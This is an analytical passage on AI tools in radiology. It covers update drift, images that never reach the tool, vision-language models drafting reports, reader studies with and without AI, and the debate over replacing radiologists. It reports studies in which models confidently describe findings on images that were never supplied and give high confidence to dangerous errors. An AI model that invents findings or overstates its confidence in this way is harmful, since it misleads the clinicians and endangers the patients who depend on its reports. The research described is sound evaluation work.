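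### New versions of the tool

A vendor's update can change an AI tool's results. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that measures the volume of lung nodules on chest CT. Shortly afterwards, the number and size of the reported nodules differed from those of the previous version. An internal audit compared the two versions on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to alter decisions about follow-up.

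The College does not name the product or give the number of scans, so these percentages may not apply to other tools. The audit also lacks a reference standard, so the new version could have been more accurate than the old one.

Even a more accurate version of the software can cause errors if doctors compare its measurements with those from the old version. Doctors judge whether a nodule may be cancerous partly by its growth, and a small difference in where the software draws the nodule's edge has a large effect on the measured volume. A sphere of diameter d has a volume of πd³/6, so if the old version measured a nodule at 6.0 mm last year and the new version measures it at 6.5 mm, an unchanged nodule appears to have grown from 113 to 144 mm³, an increase of 27%. Running the new version on last year's scan as well would avoid this error.

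Staff need to know which version produced each result. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is not precise enough to link an update to a change in a particular month, so a department would do better to record the exact date, along with the dates of scanner upgrades.

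### Examinations the tool never analyses

A tool can also fail because it never receives the image. During the 2023 evaluation in Grampian, the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, did not reach Mia because an old coding error in the IT system ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Mia rejected a further 1,260 examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. In total, more than a third of the women had no AI result.

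In the Swiss data used in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI tool could not read 4,256 of 28,016 mammograms because one site's machine was incompatible with it until September 2023. It could not read another 485 because of incomplete images or other technical problems.

An AI result can also arrive too late. In the London trial, half of the results were ready within 17.7 minutes of the mammogram, and a quarter took more than 37 minutes. That was fast enough for screening, because the first human reading came about two days later. For an emergency head scan, the radiologist might already have signed the report by then.

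The tool may also analyse the wrong images. One CT examination usually contains several series, such as thick and thin slices or images with and without contrast dye. If someone renames a scanning protocol, the software that selects a series for the tool may choose one the tool was not designed to read, and the tool may still return a score.

In many of these cases the radiologist sees an image without marks, as if the tool had analysed it and found nothing. In the earlier lung cancer example, the tool leaves 830 of the 1,000 patients unflagged at a threshold of 50, and 20 of them (2.4%) have cancer. If 29% of the X-rays never reach the tool, about 879 patients are unflagged, and about 43 of them (4.9%) have cancer. The effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 57%. The remaining flags are as accurate as before, so a radiologist who judges the tool by its flags has no reason to suspect a fault.

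The failure in Grampian did little harm because two people read every mammogram and the AI, Mia, was an additional check. It found 11 extra cancers among the 10,889 women in the evaluation, so it might have found four or five more among the women whose images never reached it. If the service had used Mia to replace the second reader and treated a missing result as agreement that the mammogram was normal, most of those women would have had only one reader.

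## Errors of models that write reports

If an image fails to reach a vision-language model, the model may still write a complete report, because it produces whatever text is likely to follow the request. A detection tool would return nothing. The model's other errors also differ from a detection tool's, and an error in a well-written paragraph is harder to notice than a misplaced mark on an image.

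### From image to sentences

A vision-language model joins an image encoder, a network that converts the image into lists of numbers, to a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. From those numbers, the instructions and the words written so far, the language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the report is finished. If x stands for the image and instructions and w_1 to w_n for the tokens, the probability of the whole report is

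P(w_1, …, w_n | x) = P(w_1 | x) × P(w_2 | x, w_1) × … × P(w_n | x, w_1, …, w_(n−1))

Suppose a draft so far reads "There is a small pleural effusion on the", and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.55 and "right" 0.45. The software writes "left". The sentence looks exactly as it would if the probability had been 0.99, so a reader can't tell that the choice was uncertain. Every later word depends on "left", so if it is wrong, the conclusion will probably repeat the mistake.

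Radiologists often write that a finding is unchanged since an earlier scan, so a model trained on their reports may write this about a patient's first X-ray. Most chest X-ray reports state that there is no pneumothorax, so the model may write this even when the image shows a small one. A request that mentions cough and fever makes the model more likely to write "pneumonia", so it may report pneumonia that the image doesn't show.

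A radiologist can check an invented finding by looking for it on the image, and a comparison by opening the archive. If the draft omits a finding, there is no sentence to check, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. The hospital also can't reduce misses by lowering a threshold, as it could with a detector, because a draft has none.

If the software draws tokens at random, it can write different draft reports for the same image. In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, four general-purpose models often changed their answers when given the same child's chest X-ray again. Their accuracy was 54% for viral pneumonia, 26% for bacterial pneumonia and 18% for normal X-rays. Models that tended to answer "viral pneumonia" whatever the image showed would produce a similar pattern.

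### Measuring how often the models are wrong

The error rate of drafted reports depends on what counts as an error. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who compared report-writing models for chest X-rays, describe a common method in which software extracts a fixed list of findings from the model's report and from the radiologist's, and researchers compare the two lists. This catches many invented and omitted findings, but it can miss some of the errors peculiar to written reports, even when the measured error rate is low. For example, if both reports mention an effusion, the lists match even when the draft puts it on the wrong side or says it has grown since a scan that never took place.

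Better measurements may be coming. The American College of Radiology said in mid-2026 that it was adding an automated assessment of report-drafting models to its national registry of imaging AI. It also helped found a consortium in which radiologists grade drafts for cases the developers have not seen.

Many recent studies test whether a general-purpose model can name a diagnosis or answer a question about an image, which is simpler than writing a report. Their results go out of date quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 difficult cases in September 2025, and the best model, GPT-5, diagnosed about 30% of them. By 20 November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, according to the same group's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Trainees scored 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. The model's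 lead over the trainees was about three cases, which is weak evidence that it was better.

The group's 2026 version tests 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest accuracy of the models and nearly matched the radiologists. The group chose hard cases to separate strong readers from weak ones, so the scores do not estimate how often a model would be wrong on a normal day's worklist.

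Models can also do badly at routine tasks. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (2026) compares three general models with two radiologists on 377 chest X-rays of patients who might have tubes or lines in place. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Device | Best model | Radiologists |
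|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.84 (Gemini) | 0.97 |
| Feeding tube through the nose | 0.69 (Claude) | at least 0.95 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter, a line into the lung artery | 0.53 (Gemini) | at least 0.92 |

The models did even worse at classifying the devices, such as recognising an abnormal feeding tube. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the radiologists between 0.26 and 0.63. A draft that calls a misplaced feeding tube satisfactory could lead a nurse to put liquid feed into a patient's lung.

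Images seem to be the main difficulty. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models averaged 84.8% on text-only questions and 59.5% on questions with images. Adding a prominent but misleading fact to the question or hinting that the more sophisticated answer was preferable lowered accuracy. A wrong detail in a doctor's request might similarly mislead a model that drafts reports.

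### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. A typical question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers often add in tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

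The invented images often showed disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and brain MRIs, 200 times each without supplying any images. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common responses, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent attention. If a fault like the one in Grampian stopped images from reaching a drafting model, the radiologist might receive an alarming report instead of a blank screen.

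A model may also ignore an image that it does receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) sets out how to look for this. If M is the model, x the image and q the question, researchers compare two responses:

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where ∅ means no image. If the two are much the same, the model may have relied on the question alone. This is indirect evidence, because a model could use the image and arrive at the answer it would have guessed.

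Models can answer many questions on standard tests correctly by guessing. On one medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of questions correctly without the images and 65.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had learned the patterns of that test, so its success is stronger evidence against the test than against the other models. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025) found that images also added little on the Japanese radiology board examination, where OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with them and 67% without.

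#### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight publicly released systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For each question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, first one that left the correct answer the same and then one that reversed it. A system that reads the image well should keep its correct answers after the first swap and change them after the second. The table shows seven of the eight systems.

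| System | Input | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | image and question | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image and question | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | image and question | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | image and question | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | image and question | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
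| MedGemma-27B-text | question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO | image only | 72.2% (findings only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Both were less accurate than MedGemma-27B-text, which was given no images. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, but a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

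Many of the unchanged answers in the last column probably come from misreading the second X-ray. RAD-DINO has only the image to go on, and it still failed to change 40.5% of its correct answers. This suggests that the better models ignore the image less often than the column's figures of about half could imply. The result is the same for a patient, but a model that misreads images needs different improvements from one that does not use them.

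On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. These figures cover yes-or-no answers from freely available models, so commercial drafting software may perform better. Before using any product, a hospital could run the same check by submitting a request with no image, then one with another patient's X-ray, and seeing whether the draft changes as it should.

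### Confidence in words and percentages

If a user asks a language model how sure it is, it may output "90%" or "highly likely". The model generates this answer token by token, like the rest of its text, and the answer is not taken from the network's internal probabilities, such as the 0.55 for "left" in the earlier example. Those probabilities would also be an imperfect measure of confidence in a finding, because they measure how likely a word is to come next, and a model may split its probability between "effusion" and "fluid" when both mean the same thing. Both the stated confidence and the internal probabilities need the same calibration check as a detector's score.

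The 2026 version of Radiology's Last Exam tests stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns more points the more confident it is, a wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer is worth s points and has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × s − (1 − p) × s = s × (2p − 1)

Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is above 50%. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 but scored lower. The Decoder reports that several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and that open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to leave to a human.

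Confidence also does not indicate whether a model used the right part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as abnormal and checked whether the answer changed. Models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on that region than in correct answers that did not.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) reports that models explaining written radiology reports to patients gave most of their dangerous errors a confidence of 8 out of 10 or more. The share was 93.8% for GPT-4o mini, 100% for Grok and 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is worrying, but it does not measure calibration. For that, a reader needs to know how many confident answers are wrong. If a model gave 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 9 out of 10, and 20 were wrong, every error would carry high confidence, but 98% of the confident answers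 would be right.

### Persuasive explanations and the reader's expertise

A study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* on 11 August 2026, examined when readers benefit from a language model's advice. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET (scans that use a radioactive tracer), first without help and then with one of two randomly assigned models. According to RT Medical's company article *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and the readers chose from a list of diagnoses.

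AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images. GPT-4o, given the clinical details and the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the model also changed, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

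The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Adequate interaction | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Adequate interaction | 2.06 |
| Better explanation by the model | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
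| Better explanation by the model | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

"Adequate interaction" presumably means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The figure of 3.82 therefore links a confident model to better decisions. It is not evidence that readers accept more suggestions, right or wrong, when the model is confident. The reason may simply be that confident suggestions were more often right. The link was weaker among experts.

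Readers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was well explained. If a reader had a 40% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise it to 53%, while the ratio of 0.54 for expertise would lower it to 26%. In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with an explanation rated 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed a dangerous fungal infection. Three of the five readers were wrong before seeing its advice, but all five chose the right answer afterwards.

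Teaching cases are usually more unusual than daily work, and ten readers is a small sample. But it is plausible that expertise protects against wrong advice, because an expert can compare the explanation with the image. Experts may still benefit less from such advice than novices do. In a study by Schramm and colleagues, 12 doctors wrote descriptions of 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that the less experienced readers benefited more. Novices have more to gain from correct advice, but they are also less able to recognise wrong advice.

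*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Separate steps may give a radiologist something to check against the image that a list does not.

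### Editing drafts at Northwestern Medicine

In 2024, Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system, introduced generative AI that drafts reports. Samir Abboud, its chief of emergency radiology, told Mint that he could previously finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and now needs about 45 to review a draft. That would save 50 minutes over 100 X-rays. This is his own estimate, and he was unusually fast to begin with, so other radiologists' savings may differ.

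Northwestern also ran an AI review of a million scans taken over a year. It picked out 70 that humans had not flagged for further review, and doctors who checked them decided that five needed more follow-up. Those five patients may have benefited, and the doctors had little extra reading to do. But the review did not measure how many abnormalities both the AI and the radiologists had missed, or how many mistakes remained in drafts the radiologists had signed.

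Faster checking could increase the number of errors in signed reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an important error and radiologists catch 80% of these errors, so that ten reach the patient's doctor. If faster checking lowered the share they catch to 60%, 20 would reach the doctor, even though the model was no worse. Counting radiologists' corrections would not reveal the problem, because fewer corrections could mean either better drafts or less careful checking. To tell the two apart, a hospital would need other radiologists to read a sample of the same images without seeing the drafts.

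## Reader accuracy with and without AI in controlled studies

In a multi-reader study, several radiologists interpret the same set of images with and without AI output, and researchers compare their answers with a reference standard. These studies are much cheaper than trials on patients and put nobody at risk. Their results depend heavily on the order of the readings and the choice of images.

### How a reader study works

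*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) is a crossover study, in which each radiologist reads every image both with and without AI. Two radiologists in Lausanne looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 100 MRI scans. In the first session, a random selection of the scans came with the AI's marks and the rest did not. The two groups were swapped in the second session, so any improvement through practice helped both conditions about equally.

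The gap between the sessions, called the washout period, gives readers time to forget the images. It lasted about 40 days in Lausanne, while other studies allow two to four weeks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether a washout of at least two weeks was long enough for chest X-rays. Radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's estimate when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

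Researchers often include extra diseased cases because a random sample would contain too few. In Lausanne, 37 of the 100 patients had an aneurysm, compared with 1–5% of adults. Readers who expect a lot of disease may report more of it, so Di Noto and colleagues did not tell the two radiologists how many patients had an aneurysm.

Readers' answers in these studies also don't affect patients, so readers may take less care than they would at work. Or they may take more, because they know their answers will be marked. The results from Agarwal and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Offering a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays.

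### A competition between 111 radiologists

In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gathered 111 radiologists in a university computer room in China. Each radiologist read 50 chest X-rays unaided and then a different 50 with AI. Each X-ray came with 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it showed a rib fracture, so the maximum score for each set of 50 was 700. With AI, the median score rose from 597 to 619, and the median time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds.

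By the time the AI appeared, the radiologists had already answered 700 questions on the same software. If A is the effect of the AI and P is the effect of practice, the study measured

A + P = 22 points

and cannot separate the two. If half the radiologists had started with the AI, the difference between their assisted and unaided scores would have been A − P, and averaging the two groups would have given A. The same problem affects the 41% fall in reading time, which may owe a good deal to familiarity with the software.

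The two halves also contained different X-rays. Guo and colleagues tried to match them for difficulty, but a slightly easier second half would have raised the scores too. Swapping the two sets for half of the readers would have dealt with this.

The result is harder to interpret because a correct "no" earns as much as a correct "yes". Guo and colleagues included at least ten cases of each abnormality among the 100 X-rays. If each abnormality had appeared exactly ten times, a reader who answered "no" to everything would have scored 630, more than the typical radiologist scored with AI. The abnormalities were probably more common than that, but the total score doesn't show whether the AI prevented missed findings or false alarms. Three of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes the software.

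### Who gains and who loses

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI, in random order. The X-rays came from 324 patients and covered 15 findings, and the sample was not enriched with abnormal cases. One group of 107 radiologists read 60 X-rays once each, half of them with AI. The other 33 read 60 X-rays four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history, with two weeks between sessions. The AI was CheXpert, an academic neural network that gave a probability for each finding but did not mark the image.

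The radiologists also gave their answers as probabilities from 0 to 100. The reference standard was the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists, and a radiologist's error was how far their estimate was from that average. If the specialists' average is 95 and a radiologist answers 80 unaided and 90 with AI, the error falls from 15 to 5 points.

Averaged over all 15 findings, the gain from AI for individual radiologists ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, so the AI made some of them less accurate. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the gain ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points. The radiologists' errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The effects on sensitivity were all positive, from 1.9% to 11.8%, while those on specificity ranged from −4.0% to 3.1%. A radiologist could therefore detect more disease with AI and still give less accurate probabilities.

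Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the gain, alone or combined. The radiologists who the combined model predicted would gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and the others gained 0.09. An ideal predictor would have separated a half that gained 0.47 points from a half that lost 0.36.

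The AI's own error was a much better guide.

| Error of the AI's probability | Radiologists' average gain |
|---|---|
| under 20 points | 0.7 |
| 20–40 points | −1.5 |
| 40–60 points | −3.6 |
| 60–80 points | −6.6 |
| over 80 points | −16.8 |

Errors in the last row were rare, with 371 assessments compared with 176,130 in the first row. The pattern also varied by finding and was reversed for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

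The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists lost 2.9 points on average when the AI's probability was 20–40 points too high, but gained 2.7 when it was 20–40 points too low. This may be because their own estimates were often too high, so even a number that was too low moved them towards the right answer. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these figures, because the AI's errors were not random and may have occurred on unusual cases. Experiments that deliberately show radiologists wrong AI output avoid this problem.

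#### Regression to the mean

In a simple comparison of each radiologist's unaided error with their gain from AI, each extra point of error went with an extra gain of about 0.31 points. This seems to confirm what a hospital might expect, that its least accurate radiologists gain most from AI.

Most or all of that relationship comes from luck. Suppose a radiologist's true average error is 10 points with or without AI. If they have bad luck on the unaided X-rays, their measured error might be 12. With AI, their measured error will probably be close to 10, so they will appear to have improved by about 2 points. A colleague with the same ability who had good luck on the unaided X-rays would appear to get worse with AI. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

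Let u be a radiologist's true unaided error, a the true error with AI, and e the luck in the measured unaided error. The slope of the line relating gain to unaided error is then

[Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because of Var(e) in the numerator. If luck accounted for 30% of the variance in the radiologists' measured errors, the slope would be 0.3 even though weaker readers gained no more than anyone else.

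The remedy is split sampling, which measures skill and gain on different cases. For a radiologist who read 30 X-rays unaided, Yu and colleagues calculated skill from 29 and used the remaining one to calculate the gain, repeating this for each X-ray in turn. Bad luck on the 29 does not affect the result on the other one. With this method and a further correction for noise in the measure of skill, the relationship between skill and gain was no longer statistically significant, though a modest real relationship could still exist.

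Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally more accurate with it. But a hospital could not use skill or seniority to predict which radiologists the AI will help. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to the tool on cases similar to the hospital's own.

### How radiologists weigh the AI against their own reading

That study uses data from the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe in full, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 227 radiologists, most of whom work for companies that report scans remotely. It focuses on two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white area where something has replaced the air in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

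The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its output and a radiologist's estimate would have had an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the AI's output brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to it, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and reading took about 4% longer. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4.0%.

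Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. AI also improved their accuracy on cases where they had been unsure, but reduced it where they had confidently, and usually correctly, judged the finding absent.

Someone who used all the evidence correctly would never do worse on average after receiving more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their estimates:

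log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds of disease from the radiologist's unaided reading, and the "AI factor" is the amount by which the AI's output should multiply them. The weight on the AI factor is b and the weight on the radiologist's own odds is d. Both would equal 1 if radiologists used the evidence correctly. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

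Radiologists who give the AI too little weight waste information, but this should not make their decisions worse, because they still move part of the way towards the right answer. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's output as unrelated to what they have already seen, even though both come from the same image.

Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist who has noticed a shadow puts the chance at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. If the AI usually gives 70% or more when a shadow this obvious is a real opacity, then 30% is a reason to doubt that this one is real, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist with the weights above would instead raise it to about 64%, because 30% is twice the usual rate and so looks like further evidence of disease.

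The model implies that radiologists moved in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of assessments, and that the AI increased their average error by 4.2 points in those cases. In 52.4% they moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1% they moved in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 9.5 points. The weighted average is a rise of about 0.2 points, close to the zero effect in the experiment as a whole.

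This explanation fits the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but they did not register the modelling method in advance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a new experiment and in the radiologists' data, that people give AI advice too little weight, though they give it more when they believe it is accurate. AI also affected radiologists differently, and 48% of those in the experiment improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. If that holds up, feedback on their past readings might help radiologists use AI better.

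### When to hand over a case instead of assisting

Agarwal and colleagues used the results to work out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the AI's output. The best choice for a given AI probability is the one that minimises

m × V + C

where V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, counted in missed diagnoses, m is the cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time, about $10 per patient. The radiologists' own decisions implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

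For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. When the AI predicted with high confidence that the finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its output. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. At the missed-diagnosis cost that led to the fewest wrong decisions, dividing cases this way was more accurate than an unaided radiologist and saved $4.90 of reading time per patient.

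This supports deferral in which the radiologist reads the image without seeing the score. Hiding the score is free, so a hospital could adopt that part of the policy without letting the AI decide any cases alone.

The case for letting the AI decide alone is weaker. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who checks an X-ray for an opacity also looks for fractures, tumours and misplaced tubes. The reference standard was the opinion of five specialists, so the results show agreement with experts, and an error the specialists shared would count as correct. The radiologists had only a short introduction to the AI, with 50 example cases. They might learn to use it better over months, which this experiment could not measure.

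### AI alone or a radiologist with AI

Studies of other tasks show that AI's effect on reader accuracy depends on how good the tool and the reader are. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five doctors on 82 hip X-rays of children under eight, 26 of which showed a fracture at the top of the thigh bone. The table compares their results with those of the Lausanne aneurysm study.

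| Task and reader | Unaided | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, two senior radiologists (AUC) | 0.862, 0.874 | 0.873, 0.886 | 0.873 |
| Hip fracture, junior radiologist (AUC) | 0.751 | 0.852 | 0.873 |
| Hip fracture, two emergency doctors (AUC) | 0.743, 0.711 | 0.814, 0.789 | 0.873 |
| Aneurysms found, senior radiologist | 41 of 47 | 41 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Aneurysms found, junior radiologist | 37 of 47 | 39 of 47 | 35 of 47 |

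In the hip study, the three less experienced doctors improved with AI but remained less accurate than the AI alone. The two senior radiologists were as accurate as the AI with or without its help. All five read the X-rays unaided first and with AI four weeks later, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The senior radiologists had the same practice and barely changed, which suggests that most of the less experienced doctors' improvement came from the AI, unless they learn more from repetition.

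The juniors' gain seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience does not predict who benefits. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the gain, because Huo and colleagues grouped the doctors by job and experience, not by their unaided scores. But this type of fracture is rare and easy to confuse with normal growing bone, so inexperienced doctors may have had more to learn from the AI than usual. The study included only three juniors, so the result may not apply to others.

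In Lausanne, the AI alone was worse than either radiologist. It missed 12 of the 47 aneurysms and averaged 1.62 false marks per scan. With AI, the median reading time rose from 89 to 103 seconds for the senior radiologist and from 107 to 122 seconds for the junior. Neither radiologist's sensitivity changed significantly. The published test result implies that the junior found eight aneurysms with AI that he had missed without it, but missed six that he had found without it. Some of these changes would probably have occurred if he had read the scans twice without AI, so a modest benefit or harm could easily go undetected in a study with two readers.

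#### The argument about replacing radiologists

In a *Radiology* editorial, Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and cardiologist Eric Topol called for AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles (RSNA, 2025). They argued that adding AI to radiologists' work does not always bring the expected improvement (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*). Rajpurkar also co-wrote the papers by Yu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, so the editorial is not independent support for those papers' conclusions.

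Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said at a panel discussion on 25 March 2026 that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He proposed having AI read breast screening images first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. This would save money and, in his view, give more women access to screening.

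David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, told the same panel that the AI his hospitals use is better than humans. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes this remark to Katz.) Lubarsky said that a negative result is wrong about three times in 10,000 for women who are not at high risk. If 6 in 1,000 of these women had cancer, the AI would have missed about one cancer in 20, and a larger share if cancer was rarer. This error rate also does not show how many healthy women the AI flags. In the Dutch screening study described earlier, AI alone recalled more than twice as many women as two radiologists did, while finding a similar number of cancers.

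Doctors criticised the idea sharply in April. The Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. Jack Brunner, who heads radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called it unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death, and accused hospitals of being willing to accept harm to cut costs.

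Some evidence supports Katz. AI can match or beat many radiologists at a narrow task, and giving them its output does not reliably make them more accurate than the AI alone. Suhail's prediction is stronger than the reader studies support. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment contributed information that the AI lacked, and in Lausanne removing them would have caused more missed aneurysms and many more false alarms. Katz's proposal would also leave radiologists unable to correct the AI's misses. Reader studies cannot measure how many patients this would harm, because a human reads every image in them and no patient's treatment depends on the answer. Randomised screening trials come closer to measuring that harm.

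## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

In the chest X-ray experiment that Yu and colleagues analysed, radiologists became less accurate as the error in the AI's probability grew, but that error may not have been the cause. Other researchers have tested the effect of AI errors more directly by planting wrong suggestions, or choosing images on which a real tool failed, and recording what radiologists do.

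Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when one's own reading would have been right. A radiologist may call back a healthy woman because the tool marked a harmless spot on her mammogram, or miss a cancer because the tool left it unmarked. These mistakes count as automation bias only if the radiologist would not have made them without the tool, so a study ideally shows how the same radiologists read the same images unaided.

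### Planted errors in mammogram ratings

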